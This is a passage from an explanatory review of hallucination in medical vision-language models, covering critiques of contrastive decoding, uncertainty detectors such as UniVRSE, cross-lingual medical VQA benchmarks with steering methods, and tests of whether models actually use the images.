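On written answers, LLaVA-Med-1.5 scored 84.9% on the SLAKE question set with MedAlign and 83.5% with PAI, the best alternative. MedAlign's lead over PAI was 1.35 points. The paper reports a lead of 1.58 points over the strongest baseline, but this is the lead over beam search. On VQA-RAD, the model scored 39.6% with MedAlign and 37.0% with beam search.

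The gains on closed questions were sometimes tiny. On the 254 questions from VQA-RAD, MedAlign answered one more question correctly than the best alternative with HuatuoGPT-Vision, and the same number with LLaVA-Med-1.5. The scores measure correct content and similarity to reference reports, so they don't directly measure how often the model invents a finding.

Feeding the teacher's image features directly into the model lowered its score. A better medical image encoder therefore isn't enough by itself, because the language model was trained to use the old encoder's features.

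### A shift towards "yes"

A method can score well on yes/no questions without improving how the model interprets images. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue that this explains much of visual contrastive decoding's success on POPE, a benchmark where "yes" is correct for half the questions.

With greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to only 39.2% of one set of questions, and its accuracy was 87.1%. Visual contrastive decoding raised the share of "yes" answers to 46.4% and accuracy to 88.6%. On another set, the model already answered "yes" too often, to 54.0% of the questions. Visual contrastive decoding raised this share to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

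This shift occurs because the model mostly answers "no" when the image is noisy. Subtracting its scores for the noisy image therefore makes "yes" more likely, whether or not the object is there.

Yin and colleagues then tried two controls unrelated to the image. One added an instruction to answer "yes" if possible, and the other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. On the first set of questions, they raised accuracy to 87.6% and 89.6%, respectively. With the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, both controls beat visual contrastive decoding.

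Another control tested the plausibility constraint. In one example, the model gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling would wrongly produce "yes" about one time in eleven. The constraint removes "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, so the model always answers "no", as it would with greedy decoding. Across nine tests with sampling, the constraint alone added 1.2 to 1.6 points, compared with 1.3 to 2.8 for the full method. The constraint therefore explains most of the gain, though the paper says it explains nearly all of it.

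These controls matter for MedHEval. With LLaVA-Med-1.5, OPERA's and PAI's gains on chest X-rays were largest for questions about symptoms, such as whether there is evidence of a pneumothorax. Accuracy on these questions rose from 65.1% to 72.9% with OPERA and to 71.5% with PAI. MedHEval doesn't report how often the model answered "yes" before and after, so a change in that rate could explain part of the rise. In a clinic, a shift towards "yes" would mean fewer missed findings but more false alarms.

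### Captions and random noise

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, July 2026) extended the critique to the model's internal computation and to newer models. On 9,000 POPE questions, visual contrastive decoding pushed 96.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's false "yes" answers further towards "yes". The size of the push barely separated false from correct "yes" answers, with an AUROC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

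Adding the same constant to every "yes" score raised accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%, more than any of the three contrastive methods did. The best constant was chosen on the same questions used to measure accuracy, which gave it an advantage. Still, a constant contains no information about the image, so higher accuracy on this test could come from either better vision or a shift in answers.

The next table shows the percentage of captions that mention an absent object, for 500 everyday photographs.

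| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with the plausibility constraint | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

In all three models, the constraint did better without the contrast, and greedy decoding did best. Replacing the contrast with random noise also lowered LLaVA's figure, to 51.4%. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 date from 2025, so the problem also affects newer models, though the internal analysis covers only LLaVA.

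Zhao and colleagues list Med-VCD as an extension of visual contrastive decoding to medicine. A convincing test of such a method would compare it with greedy decoding and with a constant shift on the same scans.

### CONCOR and the case for AvisC

The critique doesn't apply equally to every contrastive method. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) uses a test in which a general preference for "yes" can't help. The test has 2,000 everyday photographs, each with a question that offers five objects as options. The researchers read the scores before the plausibility constraint removes any options.

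For each object, they calculate $\Delta$, its score on the normal run minus its score on the contrast run. The key measure is

$$\Delta_{\text{present}} - \Delta_{\text{absent}}$$

If this difference is positive, the method favours the object that is really in the image. If both objects' scores rise equally, the difference is zero and the method has only shifted them.

The table shows accuracy on questions with one correct object. ICD creates its contrast by adding a misleading instruction, while SID does so by keeping only the least informative image tokens.

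| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InstructBLIP-7B | InstructBLIP-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 87.2% | 47.2% | 21.8% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 69.2% | 85.1% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| ICD | 77.5% | 87.7% | 41.7% | 12.8% |
| SID | 81.5% | 93.0% | 50.1% | 31.6% |
| AvisC | 83.1% | 91.0% | 71.3% | 39.8% |

Visual contrastive decoding lowered accuracy in all four models, while AvisC and SID raised it in all four. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, AvisC's correction pointed toward the correct answer on 98.3% of questions, compared with 41.6% for visual contrastive decoding. Tripling the strength of the contrast raised AvisC's accuracy to 87.2% and lowered visual contrastive decoding's to 63.3%.

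AvisC also improved answers to yes/no questions. It raised the rate of correct "yes" answers when the object was present from 74.4% to 76.0%, and lowered the rate of incorrect "yes" answers when the object was absent from 8.1% to 7.0%. A simple shift towards "yes" would have raised both rates, so it can't explain the improvement.

These models date from 2023, and the largest InstructBLIP model initially scored at about chance, so its gain may partly reflect better use of the answer format. AvisC did not reliably help on medical images. In MedHEval, it raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy on chest X-rays by 1.4 points but lowered LLaVA-Med-1.5's by 1.9. A method that helps a model use visual evidence in photographs can therefore still fail on X-rays, perhaps because the model's image encoder represents them poorly.

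### Semantic entropy with a noisy image

As with text, semantic entropy misses an error that the model repeats in every answer. Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *UniVRSE*, adapted it to check whether the answers depend on the image:

1. The model answers the question ten times, with slightly cropped, rotated or brightened versions of the image. The system groups the answers by meaning, which gives each meaning a probability $P$.
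2. The model answers again with a noisy image, which gives probabilities $P'$.
3. The system calculates $2P - P'$ for each meaning and converts the results into new probabilities with the softmax function.
4. The entropy of the new probabilities is the suspicion score.

Suppose the model gives "effusion" a probability of 0.8 and "normal" 0.2. Ordinary semantic entropy is 0.50. The UniVRSE score is 0.41 if the noise reverses those probabilities and 0.65 if it doesn't change them, so an answer that doesn't depend on the image looks more suspect.

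The published formula still misses the most confident errors. If every answer means "effusion" with both the original and the noisy image, the answers share one meaning, so the score is 0. If the noise changes every answer to "normal", the score is 0.19, so the answer that depends on the image looks more suspect than the one that ignores it.

For a full report, the system splits the text into single claims, writes a question for each and scores each claim separately. The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy and then of UniVRSE, on a scale from 0 to 100.

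| Test set | MedGemma-4B | LLaVA-Med-7B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 71.9 → 76.3 | 72.9 → 74.3 | 79.0 → 81.2 |
| SLAKE | 67.9 → 69.6 | 66.8 → 68.2 | 69.6 → 70.9 |
| Path-VQA (pathology) | 57.2 → 59.2 | 63.7 → 66.2 | 60.8 → 62.9 |
| MIMIC-Diff-VQA (chest X-rays) | 52.4 → 52.0 | 56.3 → 58.1 | 58.3 → 60.7 |
| CheXpertPlus reports | 56.8 → 59.0 | 60.2 → 62.5 | 60.2 → 61.7 |
| IU-Xray reports | 57.8 → 63.1 | 75.7 → 78.1 | 80.4 → 81.7 |

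Semantic entropy averages about 65 in the experiments with medical images, well below the 79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for text. The images may not be the cause of the lower score, since a later comparison on text questions gave only 62. The models, questions and labels all differ, so these results can't isolate the effect of moving from text to images.

UniVRSE outperformed semantic entropy in 17 of the 18 comparisons, by an average of 2 points. One of its largest gains, 4.4 points for MedGemma on VQA-RAD, is probably inflated, because Liao and colleagues compared noise levels on the same 200 questions and their standard setting is the one that scored best. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, labelled the hallucinations by comparing each answer with the reference answer, so labelling errors may also affect the scores.

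The differences between test sets are much larger than the gain from UniVRSE. With HuatuoGPT-Vision, its AUROC is 82 on IU-Xray reports but 61 on the MIMIC-Diff-VQA questions, although both use chest X-rays. A hospital would need to test the detector on its own scans and type of question before relying on it.

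## Medical image questions asked in several languages

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cross-Lingual Degradation in Multilingual Medical VQA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked the same questions about the same medical images in English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Japanese, Thai, Arabic and Bulgarian. They tested two closed models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and three open ones with 9 to 14 billion parameters.

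The 2,071 questions cover four tasks:

- Recognition questions ask whether a structure is normal or a finding is present.
- Attribute questions ask about a finding's side, position, size or severity, such as whether a mass surrounds the aorta.
- Comparison questions ask what has changed between two scans taken at different times.
- Image-and-text questions add a case history. One describes a malnourished three-year-old with a fever and asks which bacterium and treatment fit the chest X-ray.

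Google Translate drafted the other seven versions from the English, and GPT-5.4 corrected the medical terms. On the first two tasks, the share of drafts that GPT-5.4 changed ranged from 36% in Spanish to 84% in Japanese. Members of the research group with medical or linguistic training then reviewed every item.

Mean accuracy was 67.7% in English and 62.2% in Arabic, the lowest of the eight languages. The open models had their largest gap from English in Arabic, at 8.2 points, and the closed models had theirs in French, at 3.5 points. Arabic comes last because of the open models, since the closed models lost only 1.5 points there.

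| Task | Test questions | English | Lowest language | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 366 | 74.4% | 68.7% (Japanese) | 5.7 |
| Attributes | 118 | 69.2% | 61.0% (French) | 8.1 |
| Comparison over time | 268 | 59.3% | 54.1% (Arabic) | 5.2 |
| Image and text | 284 | 68.1% | 60.0% (Arabic) | 8.1 |

### Why the hardest task varies least

Comparing scans over time is the hardest task in every language, but its scores vary least between languages, so the difficulty probably lies in the images. One question is about how aeration at the base of the right lung has changed, with the options worse, unchanged, better or fully recovered. Answering it requires understanding only a few words, but also finding the same region in two X-rays, which is just as hard in English as in Thai.

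On image-and-text questions, the open models' scores fell from 58.6% in English to 46.2% in Arabic, while the closed models' scores fell only from 82.4% to 80.6%. These questions contain much more that a model can misread, and one misunderstood symptom can change the diagnosis. In an attribute question, the answer can depend on a single word, such as "left" or "surrounding". These explanations fit the scores, but the study doesn't test them, for example by shortening the case histories.

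The contrast between tasks is also weaker than it appears in the table. Scores on the comparison task have less room to fall because they start closer to guessing. If guessing gives about 25% on that task and slightly less on the image-and-text task, the models lose about 15% of their margin over guessing on the comparison task and 18% on the image-and-text task. The attribute gap depends heavily on French. Without French, it would be 5.6 points, about the same as for recognition, and with only 118 questions, chance could account for part of the French result.

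### Steering towards English

Wang and colleagues' method, MedVL-XLRepE, is a form of steering. Like the text experiment that steered English answers towards Bulgarian ones, it adds an average difference between two languages, but here the push is towards English. For Bulgarian, it works like this:

1. The model reads each of a set of calibration questions in English and in Bulgarian, with the same image. The method subtracts the Bulgarian activations from the English ones at the last token of the input, in one of the middle layers.
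2. The average of these differences over a whole task is the language vector.
3. The method groups the questions by anatomy, such as chest or head, and averages the differences within each group. It does the same for a clinical factor that depends on the task, such as the finding in question or the type of case history.
4. For a new Bulgarian question, it picks the anatomical group and the clinical group whose average Bulgarian activations are most similar to the new ones.
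5. It combines the three vectors and adds a fraction of the result to the activations as the model answers.

The combined vector is

$$v = v_{\text{language}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(v_{\text{anatomy}} + v_{\text{clinical}}\right)$$

and the new activations are

$$h' = \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{h + \lambda v}{\lVert h + \lambda v \rVert}$$

where $\lambda$, the strength, is 0.1. The division restores the activations to their original length, so only their direction changes.

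Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers, but for illustration suppose that $h$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and that the language, anatomy and clinical vectors are (2, −1), (3, −1) and (1, −1). Then $v$ is (4, −2). With $\lambda = 0.1$, $h + \lambda v$ is (3.4, 3.8), which has length 5.10. Scaling it back to length 5 gives (3.33, 3.73).

Across three models, four tasks and seven languages, steering raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 points. The average gain was 2.9 points on attributes, 2.5 on comparisons, 2.3 on image-and-text questions and 1.8 on recognition. Before steering, the open models scored an average of 5.8 points lower in the other languages than in English, so steering closed about two fifths of the gap. The largest gain was 6.33 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on image-and-text questions in Bulgarian, where accuracy rose from 62.7% to 69.0%, above the model's English score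 of 64.8%.

Accuracy rose in 80 of the 84 combinations, stayed the same in four and never fell. The paper reports a p-value below $10^{-15}$, but the test treats the 84 results as independent even though they reuse the same questions. The absence of any drop is also surprising on tests this small, where one attribute question changes accuracy by 0.85 points.

### What the ablations show

Wang and colleagues tested each part of the vector alone on Qwen3.5-9B to see which part mattered. On recognition, the language vector added an average of 0.9 points and the medical vectors 1.2, while the full method added 2.3. On attributes, the separate gains from the two parts totaled 1.1 points, while the full method added 4.0. Each part alone lowered accuracy in some languages, but in French the medical vectors alone improved recognition by 3.8 points, more than the full method's 1.4.

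Wang and colleagues conclude that the two corrections reinforce each other, but the full method may work better only because it applies a larger correction. Each medical vector is the average English-minus-Bulgarian difference within a medical group, so it already contains most of the language vector. Adding the two therefore gives roughly twice the language vector, plus some medical adjustments. In the invented example, the anatomy and clinical vectors average (2, −1), the same as the language vector. Testing the language vector alone at double strength would show whether the medical groups add anything.

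### Were the vectors built from the test questions?

Wang and colleagues split each task in half, built the vectors from one half and tested on the other. If they had built the vectors from the test questions, each vector would have contained part of the English result for the question the model was answering, and the measured gains would have overstated the gains on new patients' questions.

The two halves may still share images. The recognition and attribute questions seem to come from VQA-RAD, which has 2,248 questions but only 315 images (Yudhistira, Malik and Yudistira, *Does Language Shift Break Medical Vision-Language Models?*, 2026). Wang and colleagues balanced the halves by language and medical factor, which doesn't keep all the questions about one image in the same half. The effect of shared images is probably small, because subtracting one language from the other removes much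 of what the image contributes. Shared images are more likely to affect vectors averaged over small medical groups.

The choice of steering strength is a bigger concern, because it may have been made on the test questions. Wang and colleagues compared five strengths on Qwen's recognition questions in Bulgarian, Japanese and Chinese, and kept the best. They mention no separate set of questions for this comparison and say that all their reported results come from the test half. Steering improved Qwen's recognition by 3.5 points in those three languages and by 1.5 points in the other four. The three languages also had the lowest starting scores, which could explain the difference just as well.

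A hospital would need paired questions in English and its own language to build the vectors. Like other steering methods, this one doesn't work on the closed models, though their gaps were already smaller.

### A decoding method in other languages

Wang and colleagues' method is designed only to narrow a language gap, so it has no English gain to compare with. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing transfer in *CLAIM*, though with everyday photographs. They translated POPE's yes/no questions and tried visual contrastive decoding alongside their own steering method.

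Their method also adds an English-minus-target difference, but only to the attention heads that behave most differently in the two languages. They had found that asking questions in languages other than English could reduce attention to the relevant part of the image by about 32% in the middle layers.

Over nine versions of POPE, the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 averaged 67.0% in Bulgarian and 85.9% in English. Visual contrastive decoding raised the Bulgarian average to 67.9%, and steering raised it to 78.4%. On one of the harder versions, contrastive decoding lowered Qwen-VL-Chat's average over five languages from 70.4% to 68.0%.

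Ye and colleagues give no English score for contrastive decoding, so we can't tell from their experiment whether it helped less in other languages than in English. Contrastive decoding had mixed results in English too, where much of its effect was to shift answers towards "yes". A similar shift could account for part of the gain from steering.

### Exams in their original language

A translated benchmark usually starts from English, which may give English an advantage. *WorldMedQA-V* (Matos, Chen and colleagues, 2024) started instead from 568 exam questions with images from Brazil, Israel, Japan and Spain. Clinicians from each country checked the English translations. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy.

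| Exam | Original language | English | Original language, no image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil (89 questions) | 75.3% | 67.4% | 76.4% |
| Israel (186) | 57.8% | 63.2% | 58.4% |
| Japan (168) | 88.1% | 72.0% | 85.7% |
| Spain (125) | 71.2% | 72.8% | 70.4% |

Over all 568 questions, GPT-4o scored about 72% in the original language and 69% in English. In Japanese it scored 16 points higher than in English, which Matos and colleagues attribute to strong support for the language. Strong support could explain equal scores, but hardly a lead that large. The exams are on a government website, so GPT-4o may have memorized some questions. Any text in the images also stayed in the original language, which would have made the English version harder.

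Wang and colleagues list WorldMedQA-V as a source for their eight-language tests, and their image-and-text task also has 568 questions, so it is probably the same set. If so, because they translated from English, the questions first written in Japanese or Spanish were translated into English and then back, although the originals existed. All five of their models scored lower on this task in Japanese than in English. Running them on the original Japanese questions would show how much of that drop comes from the translation.

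praiselab-picuslab's *Multilingual Multimodal Medical Exam Dataset for Visual Question Answering in Healthcare*, known as MMMED, has 194 questions with images in Spanish, English and Italian. They cover 24 specialties, but all come from Spain's residency exam, so they can't separate the effect of language from that of one country's exam. With 194 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, nearly as large as many of the gaps in the eight-language study.

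A model can have similar accuracy in two languages even when many of its individual results differ. *PerMed-MM* (Khoramfar, Dousti and Faili, 2025) used 733 Persian exam questions with images and machine translations into six languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 62% right in Persian and 60% in English. It was right only in Persian on 64 questions and only in English on 52, so its results differed between the two versions on nearly one question in six. With a better translation, the number it got right only in Persian fell from 64 to 56. Some of the differences may be ordinary variation between runs, which a second run in Persian would have measured.

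### Right answers with invented findings

All of these exams and benchmarks use closed questions, so their scores don't measure how often a model invents a finding in a free-text report. A model can also answer correctly while inventing a finding. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) replaced the images in 60 Italian exam questions with blanks. Accuracy fell only from 88.0% to 79.5% for GPT-5-mini, from 82.8% to 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 81.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

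The models often described the missing images. When GPT-5-mini was given a blank image instead of a heart tracing, it reported a slow pulse with the upper chambers beating faster than the lower ones, then chose the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o's accuracy fell much further, from 83.2% to 55.3%, largely because it declined to answer. Declining is safer when a scan is missing, but it counts as a wrong answer on the exam. Felizzi and colleagues read the explanations by hand and don't report how often the models invented findings, and they tested only Italian.

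The text of medical image questions often reveals much of the answer. Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026) tested models on 286 questions with images from Polish specialist exams in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, and found that the models got more from the question text than from the image. The models did better than chance even when they saw only the answer options.

Open answers again raise the problem of scoring across languages. Yudhistira and colleagues translated all of VQA-RAD, including its open questions, into Indonesian and tested seven models. Average accuracy fell from 45% to 20% when an answer had to match the reference exactly, but only to 37% when the scoring accepted listed equivalents in either language, such as *paru* for "lung". About two thirds of the apparent loss therefore came from the scoring. Some of the remaining 8-point drop may come from translation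 errors, because a small model did the translation and no radiologist checked it.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Med-StepBench*, test models on invented findings more directly, with matching text in Vietnamese and English. They took 12,500 pairs of PET and CT scans with their Vietnamese reports, and altered true statements to add a false abnormality, a wrong measurement or a disease the patient didn't have. The model must classify each statement as fitting the images or not. About 70% of the statements are false, so a model that rejected everything would score about 70%.

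Like MedHalu, Med-StepBench tests only whether models can spot invented content. None of these studies compares how many findings models invent when they write reports in two different languages. MedHEval counted invented findings in chest X-ray reports, but only in English. Repeating that count in Vietnamese would require a program that finds the same 14 labels as accurately in Vietnamese reports as in English ones.
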